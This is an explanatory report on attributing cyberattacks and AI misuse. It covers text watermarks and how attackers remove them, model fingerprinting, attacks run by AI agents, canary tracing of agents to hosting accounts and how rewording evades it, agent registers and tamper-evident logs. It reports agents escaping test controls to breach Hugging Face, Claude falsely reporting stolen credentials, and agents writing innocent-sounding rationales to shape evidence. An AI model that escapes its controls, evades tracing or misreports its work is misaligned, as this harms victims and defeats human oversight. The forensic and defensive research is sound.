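This is a large fall, but FireEye's count had no comparison group, and it includes espionage that the agreement allowed. The decline also began around the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. The indictment could explain that timing, but so could Xi's reorganisation of the army and his campaign against corruption, which may have made it riskier for officers to hack for private clients. FireEye could also count only the intrusions it detected, so the count would have fallen if hackers had become better at hiding.

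By November 2018, a senior official at the US National Security Agency was saying publicly that China had gone beyond what the agreement allowed. A month later, American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over Operation Cloud Hopper, a long hacking campaign that reached companies through the firms that managed their computers. The EU's first cyber sanctions also covered this campaign, according to EEAS's *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks*.

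American pressure probably did reduce commercial theft for a time. Unlike the threat against Russia, this one was aimed at companies that needed access to the American market, and it came with an offer Xi could accept. But the reduction didn't last, and some of the theft may have moved from army units to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to catch.

### Why attacks have not been worse

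A more favourable reading of the record emphasises how rarely states have carried out severe attacks. *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), by the political scientists Brandon Valeriano and Ryan Maness, found 110 cyber incidents between rival states in public records from 2001 to 2011. The incidents involved only 20 of the 126 pairs of rivals studied, and most did limited damage. On this reading, states keep their attacks below the level that would bring severe retaliation because they expect their victims to identify them if they go further.

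Russia's behaviour towards power grids fits this reading. GRU hackers allegedly caused blackouts in Ukraine in 2015 and 2016. The Treasury Department says that Russian government hackers have also targeted American energy and nuclear facilities since at least March 2016, but they are not known to have cut power there. The United States could retaliate far more severely than Ukraine could. Investigators would also try harder to identify who caused an American blackout, as they seem to after deadlier terrorist attacks, so the attacker would be more likely to get caught.

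But Russia was already fighting in Ukraine and had much less to gain from a blackout in the United States. States may also hold back because a destructive attack reveals network access that they would rather keep for spying. Valeriano and Maness counted incidents without testing which of these motives explains the restraint, and their data cannot include attacks nobody discovered or reported.

NotPetya is also hard to reconcile with the favourable reading. It did billions of dollars of damage in countries that could have retaliated harshly but responded with sanctions and indictments. Either the level of damage that brings severe retaliation is very high, or governments treated the damage outside Ukraine as an accident. A state that meant to stay below that level could still exceed it with a worm it couldn't control.

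States also break into each other's networks even when they refrain from using that access to cause damage. In February 2024 American agencies warned that a Chinese group called Volt Typhoon had been inside the networks of American power, water and transport companies, in some cases for at least five years. They believed it was preparing to disrupt those services in a war. Fear of retaliation did not prevent the intrusions, though it may explain why the group has not disrupted the services.

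## Watermarks and model fingerprints

The investigators who identified state hackers relied heavily on things the hackers had reused, such as servers, code and nicknames. When an AI model does part of the work, the text, images or sound it produces may also contain evidence of their origin.

Suppose a hospital evacuates two wards because of a voice message that seems to come from its director, but the director never recorded it. Proof that AI made the recording would help clear the director, and identifying the model would tell investigators which company to approach. But they can't punish anyone until they know who told the model to make it.

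A watermark is a statistical or hidden signal that a developer places in AI output so that a detector can recognise the source later. It can show that AI made something and, if each developer uses its own signal, whose model produced it. It can point to a person only if it carries a code for the user's account. A model fingerprint is a feature of a model's behaviour or parameters that identifies the model or shows which model it derives from, but not who used it.

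### How a text watermark works

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the "green list" method, which many later text watermarks build on. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Before each one, it gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, typically 50,000 or more, and tokens with higher scores are more likely to come next. The watermark changes those scores slightly:

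1. A program combines the previous token with a secret key to produce a number.
2. That number sets a random number generator, which divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The green list might contain a quarter of all tokens.
3. The program adds a fixed bonus to the score of every green token.
4. The model picks its next token as usual, and the program draws up new lists for the one after that.

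A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by *e*², or about 7.4. If the green tokens had a combined probability of 25%, they now have 71%. Readers are unlikely to notice, because the lists keep changing and some green word will usually fit. Where only one word fits, the bonus makes little difference. If the model assigns a 99.9% probability to "Obama" after "Barack" and "Obama" is on the red list, the model will still write it more than 99% of the time.

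The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists, counts the green tokens and calculates a score:

*z* = (*G* − *γT*) / √(*Tγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *T* is the number of tokens, *G* is the number of green ones and *γ* is the green list's share of the vocabulary. A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. If a quarter of the vocabulary is on the green list, a 200-token text will have about 50 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 6.1. A text with 80 green tokens is 30 above that average, so its score is about 4.9.

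The usual bell-curve approximation for this test gives an unmarked text about a one in two million chance of scoring this high. An exact calculation gives about one in 450,000, because the approximation is less accurate so far from the average. With either figure, a score this high is strong evidence that a single text is watermarked, but a detector that checks millions of texts would produce several times as many false alarms as the approximation predicts.

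Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the method on about 500 texts of 200 tokens each, using a small model and a green list with half the vocabulary. The texts contained 159.5 green tokens on average, compared with the 100 expected by chance. With a threshold of 4, the detector caught 98.4% of the texts. Most of those it missed were predictable, such as memorised passages that the model repeated almost word for word.

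### How false accusations multiply

If scores for unmarked text follow a bell curve, a detector with a threshold of 4 will wrongly flag about three unmarked texts in 100,000. Suppose a social media company checks 10 million posts, 1,000 of which came from the watermarked model. The detector catches 984 of those, but it also flags about 300 posts by people who never used the model, so almost a quarter of the flagged posts are false positives. A threshold of 5 would reduce the false positives to about three, but the detector would miss more short or predictable texts.

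A score of 4.5 is therefore much stronger evidence when it comes from a threatening letter that police already had other reasons to link to the model than when it comes from one post out of 10 million.

Repetition can also cause false positives. The formula counts every token as separate evidence, so human-written text that repeats a phrase 20 times may get a high score just because the phrase happens to be green. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each repeated phrase only once.

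Identifying the user is even harder. A watermark would need 30 bits to give each of a billion accounts its own code, since 2³⁰ is about 1.07 billion. *BiMark* (2025) describes a method for hiding a message of several bits in text, which recovers messages from short texts up to 30% more often than earlier methods.

A developer could instead give each user a separate key and test a suspicious text against all of them. With a billion keys and a threshold of 4, about 30,000 innocent users would match. To reduce the expected number of innocent matches to 0.001, the developer would need a threshold of about 7, which usually requires a longer text.

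### What companies use now

Google's watermark, SynthID, covers text, images, audio and video, and Google said by November 2025 that it had marked more than 20 billion items. The text version uses secret scores to choose between candidate tokens. In a live test that Google DeepMind published in 2024, users rated nearly 20 million responses from its Gemini model and scored the marked ones about as highly as the unmarked ones. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Anthropic explained in August 2026 how it would mark the text of its model Claude. It also reports that experts reject the claim that watermarks make AI writing worse.

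Many companies also attach signed provenance data, usually in a format called C2PA. The software that makes an image records the image's origin and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Any later change to the image or the record invalidates the signature, and a forger would need the company's private key to make a new valid one. A valid signature is therefore better proof than a watermark score, and a detector can check it without statistics.

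However, the record is only attached to the file, so it disappears if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips it out. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with signed provenance data to eight large platforms. Only YouTube told viewers anything about its origin, and they had to open the description to see it.

Watermarks tend to last longer because they are part of the words or pixels. Kirchenbauer and colleagues analyzed a strict version of their method, which bans red tokens altogether. They calculated that if an editor who knew the lists changed 200 tokens in a 1,000-token text as damagingly as possible, the score would still be about 6.3. More thorough rewriting can remove a watermark, though, and a short excerpt may contain too few tokens to test.

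A text without a watermark may still come from an AI model, since the watermark may have been removed or the model may never have added one. A text with a watermark may also be a forgery. Someone who learned a company's lists of green tokens could write a text full of them to make it look like the work of that company's model. Publishing the detection key lets anyone check a text but also makes such forgeries easier.

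### Can a watermark be permanent?

*Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) proves that no watermark can withstand every attacker if attackers can judge whether an altered output is still good and can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving its quality.

An attacker can try to remove a watermark by repeatedly changing one good answer to a request into a slightly different good answer. After enough steps, the result will have almost nothing to do with the original answer. It will probably pass as unmarked, because most good answers can't carry the watermark. If they did, the detector would flag the work of many people who had never used the model. The attacker doesn't need the key or a description of the watermark, and the same argument applies to images.

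The proof shows that removal is possible, but not that it is easy in practice. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (2025) explains that the proof also assumes a series of small changes can turn any good answer into any other. The paper tested such attacks on text and found that every text still had traces of its origin after hundreds of edits. The automatic judges of quality were right only 77% of the time. The attacks removed the watermark in 26% of cases, but the figure fell to 10% when it included only cases where people confirmed that the text was still good.

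Those results are encouraging for watermarks, but they are likely to get worse as AI models improve. The judges were AI models, and better ones make the proof's first assumption more realistic.

Watermarks make attribution much more likely for some offenders than for others, so they work best as a deterrent against careless people who use ordinary services. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate with a popular app may leave the watermark in place. An intelligence agency preparing a false flag would try to remove it or would use a model that never had one.

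### Marking duties in force

The European Union, China and California all now require companies to mark AI output:

| Place | In force since | Text covered? | What the hidden mark must show | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Yes | That AI made or altered the content | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
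| China | 1 September 2025 | Yes | That AI made it, the provider's name or code, and a content number | Set by other laws |
| California | 2 August 2026, amended 30 September 2026 | No | The provider, the system and version, the time and date, a unique identifier, and whether AI created or altered the content | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately |

The EU's AI Act originally set the August date for every system, but an amendment gave systems already on the market four more months. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) sets out the fines that companies have risked since that period ended. The amended act (EUR-Lex) puts the EU's AI Office in charge of most systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and lets it inspect those companies' premises and records.

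The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. It asks for signed metadata and an invisible watermark, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news media. Signatories must also offer a free way to detect their marks. Someone with a suspicious image may have to try one company's detector after another, so the code gives signatories until 2 February 2027 to provide a way to find the right one.

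The act calls for marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, but IPTC says that no existing technique meets all four criteria. The EU was still working on common technical standards when the last deadline passed on 2 December, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026). The law firm Slaughter and May points out that it is also unclear who would be liable if a bad actor removed the mark from a fake video and spread the video.

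China requires AI-generated content to carry a visible label and a hidden one in the file's metadata, and forbids people from maliciously removing or forging either. A provider may leave out the visible label if the user asks, but must then record who received the content and keep that record for at least six months. The record could help investigators find the person responsible if they request it before the provider deletes it.

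California's legislature delayed the start of the state's law from January to August 2026 (Morgan Lewis, *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative*, 2026). The law originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. On 30 September, an amendment called SB 1000 removed that threshold and the duty to offer users a visible label, with immediate effect (text in CalMatters' database, 2026). The European code resembles California's law partly because its drafters drew on that law, according to *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), from Senator Josh Becker's office.

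More duties take effect on 1 January 2027. Large platforms in California will have to detect provenance data and show it to users. A second amendment, listed on CalMatters, forbids them from knowingly stripping that data when people upload or download files. Websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly include models that do not mark the images, video or audio they generate. Camera makers have until 2028 to offer similar marks.

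None of these laws requires the mark to name the user. The European code discourages companies from putting private information in the metadata, and California forbids public checking tools from revealing personal information without the person's consent. These limits protect the many people who use AI for harmless purposes. A company might still be able to use California's unique identifier to find the user's account, if it has kept the records.

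Regulators can check most of this before any harm occurs by generating an image on a public service and seeing whether it carries the required mark. This is ex ante verification and is much easier than looking for hidden chips, but it only covers public services.

### Tracing one model to another

An investigator who obtains a copy of an unknown model can test whether it derives from a known one. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) does this by comparing the two models' parameters. The artificial neurons in a layer have no natural order, so a researcher can shuffle them, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. If models A and B were trained separately, A should resemble the real B no more than it resembles shuffled copies of B. The chance that the real B is closer to A than any of 999 shuffled copies is one in 1,000 for separately trained models.

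The paper applied such tests to all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair. The tests still worked when a developer had trained one of the models much further. They also confirmed what Mistral's chief executive had already said, that Miqu-70B, a model that leaked from the French company in 2024, was derived from Meta's Llama 2-70B.

The exact probabilities no longer hold if someone has deliberately disguised the parameters. The paper's alternative test, which compares the activity of neurons inside the two models, still works after such disguises and after changes to the model's structure. It reliably identified related models in the experiments, but it has no guaranteed error rate.

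Often an investigator can only send questions to the model and read its answers. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) relies on further training usually changing a model only a little. Its test sends the same prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a group of unrelated models, and counts how often their answers match. If the suspect matches the parent on 620 of 1,000 prompts, for example, and matches no unrelated model on more than 450, the difference is much too large to be due to chance.

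In tests on more than 600 models, the method found 80–90% of the models derived from the suspected parent, but 5–10% of the models it flagged were not derived from that parent. This error rate is low enough for a flag to serve as a lead but too high to justify a penalty. The share of false accusations would be higher in a search where few of the suspects derived from the parent. The tested models had at most about 4 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have.

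*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) gets stronger results by using the developer's training records. Language models memorize text slightly better when it appears late in training. If the developer shuffled the training documents at random, an unrelated model should recall the later ones no better than the earlier ones, so a model that does recall them better probably derives from the developer's. The paper reports tests on more than 40 models that others had made by training open models further. In all but six cases, the probability of such a strong pattern arising by chance was around one in 100 million or less.

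The same approach can sometimes link a text to a model without a watermark. A few hundred tokens can be enough, but the developer must first repeat the last part of training several times with the documents in different orders. Another version avoids this retraining but needs several hundred thousand tokens, far more than a ransom note contains.

Developers may not want to reveal the training data that these tests need, because of copyright disputes or because competitors could use it. The paper suggests that they disclose the order of only some documents, such as Wikipedia articles, so that outsiders can check the result.

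### Open-weight models

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can usually avoid its watermark, because a separate program typically adds the mark and they can choose not to run it. Developers can instead train the model to produce marked output, but further training may weaken the mark.

Fingerprints survive further training better than watermarks do, but a match with an open-weight model hardly narrows the list of suspects. Meta had counted a billion downloads of its Llama models by March 2025. A match with a Llama model might at most support a claim against Meta. A match with a model its developer had never released would be more useful, because it would be strong evidence of theft.

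California's rule for download sites may reduce the number of unmarked image models in circulation, but it can't affect copies that people already have. The law also doesn't require watermarks on text.

### When the harm is an action

Watermarks are also weaker in code than in prose, because the rules of a programming language leave fewer choices for the next token. Kirchenbauer and colleagues give the example of a standard loop, whose first few tokens largely determine the rest.

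Suppose a malicious script has 200 tokens and the model had a free choice for only 15% of them. With a quarter of the vocabulary on the green list and a bonus of 2, the script would contain about 64 green tokens instead of 50. Its score would be about 2.3, well below a threshold of 4. Such a script would need, on average, about 630 tokens to reach the threshold.

Many attacks leave even less to test. If an AI agent logged in to a hospital's network with a stolen password, copied the patient records and deleted the backups, the logs would show only commands that a person could have typed. A phishing email or ransom note might carry a watermark if the attacker had used a watermarked model to write it. Otherwise, investigators would have to search the records of the companies that supplied the model and the servers for the account that gave the agent its instructions.

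## Attacks run by AI agents, and tracing an agent to its operator

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks a step, carries it out with software tools, reads the result and picks the next one. The operator, who runs the agent, often doesn't own the computers that run the model. In that case, the agent sends each request to a company that hosts the model, and the company logs the request under a customer's account. If such an agent attacked a hospital, investigators would need the hospital's logs to see what the agent did and the company's logs to see which account it used.

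### What investigators could establish in three attacks

In November 2025 Anthropic announced that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its coding tool, Claude Code, to automate most of a spying campaign. Axios' *The age of AI-powered cyberattacks is here* (2025) reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, including banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into several. Every instruction to the model had passed through Anthropic's servers, so the company could see what the hackers had asked for, when, and from which accounts. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out how far it extended, and banned the accounts. Just Security, an online journal on law and national security, quotes Anthropic's description of the busiest period, when the hackers' system sent several requests a second, faster than any person could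 type them.

These records are good evidence that particular accounts ran the campaign. They are weaker evidence that the Chinese state was behind it, because a customer can give a false name and hide their location. Anthropic may have had other evidence, such as information from governments, but it did not publish what connected the accounts to China. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much Anthropic relied on account records in concluding that the Chinese state was responsible. Some also doubted how well the campaign had worked, since Claude had reported stealing data and credentials that it had not obtained.

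In Taiwan, investigators had the attackers' files but no account records. CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* reports that Dream, an Israeli security company, found an online archive of nearly 1,400 files from the operation. Up to eight agents had spent four days in early July 2026 mapping 21 government systems. They compromised at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records.

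The files showed that the attackers had coordinated their agents with two free programs, Hermes and OpenClaw. Both programs work with many models, and Dream could not determine which one the attackers had used, according to *Dark models* (Lee, 2026). Nobody outside the operation therefore knew which company, if any, might hold records of the account. The programs are a poor clue to the attackers' identity because anyone can download them. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* mentions a different operator who used the same agent software.

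Taiwan's digital ministry blamed overseas hackers but named no country or group, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026). Experts suspect the hackers were from China, but neither Taiwan nor Dream would confirm this, according to Liu's *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*.

Google reported the third attack in November 2026. Its analysts believe it was the first to run from start to finish without a person directing any stage. The targets included French media, entertainment and education websites. According to *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026), the analysts named no group or state but attributed the attack to Russian speakers because of Russian-language comments in the code. One was a note to the user on where to enter API keys, the codes that identify a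 customer to an online service.

Comments like these are weak evidence. People speak Russian in many countries, and a language model can write comments in any language on request, so a false flag of this kind takes almost no effort. The API keys may be a better lead. The attackers combined leading hosted models with models on their own machines, so a company that hosts one of those models may have a record of the account used for part of the attack.

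None of the three public findings named a person whom a court could punish.

### What a hosting company can see

Anthropic got further than Dream mainly because it hosted the model. An attacker can avoid relying on a host by running an open-weight model on their own computers. But many people who use open-weight models don't run them themselves. As Chocron, Gressel and colleagues point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), companies such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI host these models and also have customer accounts and logs.

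A company may also have the records but not disclose them. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research company, found that Chinese state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began using DeepSeek's and other open models. OODA Loop's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* reports that the researchers could not always identify the model. DeepSeek offers its models as downloads and through its own servers, so it would have records of hackers who used the servers. But Lee writes that the Chinese developers do not report criminal misuse of their models, so a victim abroad might never learn that those records exist.

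Account records can sometimes identify an organisation that hides behind false names. According to Just Security, Anthropic disclosed in February 2026 that three Chinese AI companies had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's abilities. The accounts had already exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, so the discovery came too late to prevent much of the copying. A single attacker with one false account would leave far less of a pattern.

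The records can also point to the wrong party. SecurityBrief describes an intrusion, reported by Google, in which someone got into an organisation's cloud account and ran AI services from it. The AI requests would have appeared under the victim's name. Cybersecurity Dive reports that hackers are stealing AI credentials and taking over organisations' cloud systems. Investigators can therefore start with an account, but punishing its holder without further evidence would risk punishing the wrong party.

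Even a transcript of everything the attacker told the model may not reveal who the attacker was. Trend Micro, a security company, used leaked conversations with an AI agent to reconstruct intrusions into six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026. It still refers to the attackers only by the label SHADOW-AETHER-040 and treats them as a group, while Chocron and colleagues describe what seems to be the same case as the work of one person.

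### Noisy attacks and quiet ones

Automated attacks tend to leave a lot of evidence. Google's analysts found that the tools in the November case gave up stealth for speed and left conspicuous traces. In *China's AI-Enabled APT Operations Are Getting Interesting*, Uren (2026) calls the Claude campaign "error-prone and noisy". In the Taiwan case, the attackers left their whole archive where a security company could find it.

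A noisy attack is easier to notice and reconstruct, but investigators may still learn little about who was responsible. Dream had nearly 1,400 files but could not identify the model, let alone the people. Automation also removes some of the human habits that investigators have relied on, such as the lunch breaks taken by the Chinese officers whom American prosecutors charged in 2014.

The noise may also be limited to early, careless attempts. In August 2026 the security company Bitdefender described a spying group it named SilkParasite, which seems to use AI to write its software while people run the operations carefully. Uren explains that the group made seven programs for controlling victims' computers, five of them previously unknown. Two of the programs share an overall design, but their code is structured differently, and one is written in the programming language Go and the other in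 C++. Bitdefender suspects that the group gave an AI the same specification twice.

Shared code becomes a weaker clue if AI makes it easy to rewrite a program in another language. Bitdefender still connected all seven programs to one group, and it found traces of AI-assisted work, such as placeholder encryption keys. But these traces suggest only that the programmer used AI, and Bitdefender had just medium confidence in a link to China.

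### Planting something for the agent to read

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, each company at first had only its own part of the evidence. Chocron and colleagues propose a way to connect the two parts. An investigator places distinctive content, which they call a canary, where the agent will read it. If the agent passes the canary to a hosted model, the canary appears in the hosting company's logs alongside the customer's account. It can lead to the account because it is in the model's input, whereas a watermark is in the output.

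The procedure has four steps:

1. An authority, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts the canary in a message, web page or file that the agent is about to read.
2. It notes when the agent read the canary, and asks hosting companies to search a short period around that time.
3. Each company searches its own logs for sessions that contain the canary. The authority doesn't see the other customers' conversations.
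4. The company ranks the matching sessions and either acts on the accounts itself or passes them to the authority for investigation.

The simplest canary is an unusual string, such as a made-up case number. In the experiments, exact search found every reference code planted in a conversation and every random identifier planted in a server's replies, provided the string reached the model. Some did not, because many agents strip or summarise a web page before the model sees it. Even when a language model summarised the page, the best-placed strings survived more than 60% of the time.

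An operator who wants to hide can have another program reword everything before the hosted model sees it, so an exact string would not survive. For this case, Chocron and colleagues use properties of the content. These might be the caller's mood, habits of speech and way of framing a topic in a conversation, or the purpose, layout and style of a web page. No single property is unusual, so the authority picks several at random from a long list and keeps the choice secret. The company then uses a trained classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of them.

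They tested this in three settings. The first used about 200,000 artificial conversations and a list of 30 properties. The second used real web pages, as an agent that collects information might read them. In the third, an agent attempted 15 practice hacking challenges in an isolated environment. These are the results with five planted properties, where a match required three of the five in conversations and four of the five in the other settings:

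| Setting | Marked sessions found | Found after general rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked sessions wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Practice hacking | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

The operator who did the targeted rewriting knew the full list of properties but not which five the authority had chosen. The rewriting worked well in conversations because a short message expresses each property in only one or two places, whereas a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text.

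The last column matters most for anyone facing an accusation. If a hosting company searches 100,000 conversations at an error rate of 1.5%, about 1,500 conversations unrelated to the attack would match along with the attacker's. A stricter rule, which requires six of nine planted properties, cuts the error rate to 0.2%, or about 200 unrelated conversations, but finds only 79% of the marked conversations.

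Repeating the test with fresh properties would reduce the number of innocent matches. If the errors were independent, an innocent account's probability of matching all three times would be 0.015³, so the expected number of innocent matches among 100,000 would fall to about 0.3. The right account would match all three times about 90% of the time (0.964³). Real errors would not be fully independent, since a customer who is angry in one conversation may well be angry in the next.

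The figures for the other two settings are less certain. The marked pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. The false-match rate for hacking comes from only 150 sessions, so a single error changes it by about 0.7 percentage points.

Evasion makes the agent less effective, because the agent needs the content that its operator is distorting. The hacking agent solved 46% of its challenges when nobody had marked them. In separate runs with six or seven planted properties it solved 39% and 31%, and targeted rewriting cut these to 17% and 9%. An operator could instead refuse to process anything that contains too many of the listed properties. Escaping the stricter rule for conversations this way would mean abandoning 84% of ordinary conversations, and the equivalent loss in the hacking tests was 43% of unmarked sessions. That would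 hurt a scammer who depends on volume more than a spy who can do without nearly half of the possible targets.

The method requires hosting companies to keep searchable logs and to agree in advance which authorities may ask for a search. It also requires the agent to still be active, or the victim to have planted canaries before the attack. A hospital, for example, could place a few decoy patient records in its system and note the time if anything opens them. A real record number might also work if the operator had not reworded the input, because any long string works if the agent read it and nobody else's agent did in the same period.

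The method can't trace an agent to an operator who runs the model on their own machines, or to one whose hosting company refuses to search or is helping the attacker. When it succeeds, it finds an account, which may be stolen or in a false name. Chocron and colleagues accept that ordinary investigation is good enough for a single incident, but argue that there will soon be too many incidents for investigators to piece together the records of several companies each time.

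### A register of agents' owners

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and had more than 1.5 million agent accounts within days. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026) reports that about 17,000 people controlled these accounts, an average of nearly 90 each. A badly configured database then exposed 1.5 million access tokens, which would have let other people act as those agents. An agent's account name was therefore weak evidence of who was operating it.

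One way to make agents traceable is to register them under their owners' verified identities. Most such schemes show the owner's identity to the companies the agent deals with. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, describe a Chinese national register that hides the owner's identity from those companies and splits it between two government agencies. They helped build the system and wrote before its launch, due between July and September 2026, so they report no results from its use.

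Registration works like this:

1. The owner proves their identity once to a service of the Ministry of Public Security, which includes a face check.
2. The ministry gives the State Information Center, a separate government body, a reference number for that person but no name.
3. The owner registers each agent with the centre. The agent has its own cryptographic key, and the centre issues a credential that connects the key to the owner's digital identity.
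4. When the agent uses a service that requires registration, it presents proof that a verified person or organisation stands behind it. The service keeps the proof but doesn't learn who that is.

If a registered agent defrauds a shop, the shop's record shows which agent made the purchase. A legal authority then orders the centre to hand over that agent's reference number, and orders the ministry to identify the owner registered under it. Neither agency holds both the agent's details and the owner's name, so a thief who broke into one of them would learn little. He et al. argue that a legal remedy depends on linking the action to an agent and the agent to a person. Without the second link, even a complete record of the agent's actions doesn't identify anyone to sue.

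The safeguard is legal, not technical. Both agencies belong to the same state, and nothing in the software stops the state from ordering both to answer improperly. Each agency can log its own half of a search, but no overseer can currently combine the logs to check the whole search, and the system does not tell the owner about the search. He et al. acknowledge all of this and concede that a cryptographic design requiring several parties to jointly unlock an identity would resist abuse better.

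The register has larger gaps as a tool against attackers. Registration is voluntary and matters only where a service demands it. An agent that breaks into a hospital's network doesn't present a credential, so investigators would have to rely on ordinary evidence. The register also can't help trace an unregistered foreign agent, and a foreign court may not be able to get an answer from the Chinese agencies.

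A criminal could also pay or coerce somebody else to register the agent. The trace would then lead to that person instead of the criminal, and that person might have too few assets to pay damages. He and colleagues expect a black market in verified identities, like those that other real-name systems have produced. Because the identity check happens only once per person, one recruit could register many agents. And when an agent creates further agents that share its key, the record shows only that one of the group acted.

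The register therefore suits disputes in which the agent had to deal openly with a service, such as fraud or a broken contract. An owner who knows a court can find them has more reason to supervise the agent. But someone who plans a crime from the start can leave the agent unregistered or use a recruit.

### Records that suspects can't rewrite

Evidence about an agent often comes from the software that ran it, and an agent or operator who expects an investigation can shape that evidence beforehand. The agent might write innocent-sounding reasons for its actions, or someone who controls the logs might delete a few entries. In *HANSARD*, Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026) assume that the suspects produce the record. They propose a design for forensic readiness, which means keeping trustworthy records in case of a later investigation.

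HANSARD places recording programs, called witnesses, at five points that an agent has to pass in order to do anything:

- a request to a model
- the use of a tool
- a message to another agent
- a change to stored memory
- the handing of a task to another agent

The witnesses are ordinary programs that the agents can't instruct. Each entry in the record contains a short code computed from the previous entry, so altering an old entry invalidates every later code. The witnesses continuously publish summary codes in a public log so that outsiders can compare them with the record.

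This shows whether somebody changed an entry, but not whether somebody left one out. The witnesses therefore number the entries on each channel. If entry 42 follows entry 40, investigators know that entry 41 is missing, even if they never find out what it contained. A witness can't record an action that goes through a channel it doesn't watch, so the operator has to list the unwatched channels before the system starts. If someone corrupts all the witnesses within one company, that company's record may look consistent, and investigators could then detect the fraud only by comparing the record with another company's.

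Sardianos and colleagues also limit what investigators may conclude from each kind of record:

| Tier | Evidence | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | A plausible story from ordinary logs | A hypothesis |
| E1 | A sealed record from one witness, with proof that it is intact and complete | A description of what was recorded |
| E2 | The same, plus replays that test what caused the harm | A claim about the cause |
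| E3 | The same, plus independent witnesses in separate organisations | A claim that names the person or organisation responsible |

Later work cannot raise the tier if the operator didn't set up the necessary recording beforehand. Under these rules, the archive from Taiwan would justify only a hypothesis, because it has no sealed record to support it.

### When no single agent caused the harm

An operator can also spread a harmful act over many interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would have made no difference. Sardianos and colleagues call this attribution laundering. Suppose three agents, A, B and C, can each delete a hospital's backups, and each will do so if the others don't. B deletes them. Investigators replay the recorded events without B, and in 95% of the replays A or C deletes the backups instead. Removing only A or only C changes nothing. Blame usually depends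 on whether the harm would have happened without the agent, so almost none falls on any of the three.

Investigators can also run HANSARD's replay with A and C kept inactive, as they actually were. If B is removed from that replay, the backups survive, so B counts as a cause. The finding records that investigators had to keep two other agents inactive to show this.

A second calculation measures how far the harm depended on the group. Let *v* be the amount by which the probability of harm falls when investigators remove an agent or a set of agents. Then

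*ρ* = (*v*(all agents) − the sum of *v* for each agent alone) / *v*(all agents)

In the example, removing all three agents always prevents the harm, so *v* for the group is 1. Individually, *v* is 0.05 for B and zero for A and C, so *ρ* is 0.95. A value near 1 means that no agent was decisive by itself, which is a reason to look at whoever assembled the group. If the three had worked in sequence, with each step essential, removing any one would have prevented the harm. Each agent's *v* would then be 1, and *ρ* would be (1 − 3)/1, or −2.

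Nobody has yet tested how well this number separates guilt from ordinary engineering. Companies often run several identical agents so that the system keeps working if one fails, and such a system would also get a high score. A company that hosts a model may also change it without notice, in which case investigators would be replaying the events with a different model. Sardianos and colleagues say that investigators should then make no claim about causes.

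Nobody has built HANSARD in full, and its overhead in a busy system is unknown. It also depends on how long companies keep records. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for the operators of high-risk systems, but an intrusion can go unnoticed for longer, and a lawsuit can take years. The short codes that prove a record is genuine take up little space, so HANSARD would keep them for years, but they can't restore a record that the company has deleted.

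An attacker who builds their own agents has no reason to install any of this. The design is more useful when criminals hijack a legitimate company's agents, or when agents from several companies cause harm together. Each company then has a motive to keep good records, since the records may be its best proof that someone else was at fault.

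## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face stopped them, reported the intrusion to law enforcement and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could hack. They had got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet, and OpenAI hadn't noticed that they were attacking another company. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its agents on 20 July and announced this the next day. Because OpenAI had both developed the models and run the agents, there was no separate customer to find.

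### When the intrusion took place

Early accounts gave different dates for the attack. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, dated it to 9–13 July, while Reuters, as relayed by the security company Adversa AI, dated it to 11–13 July.

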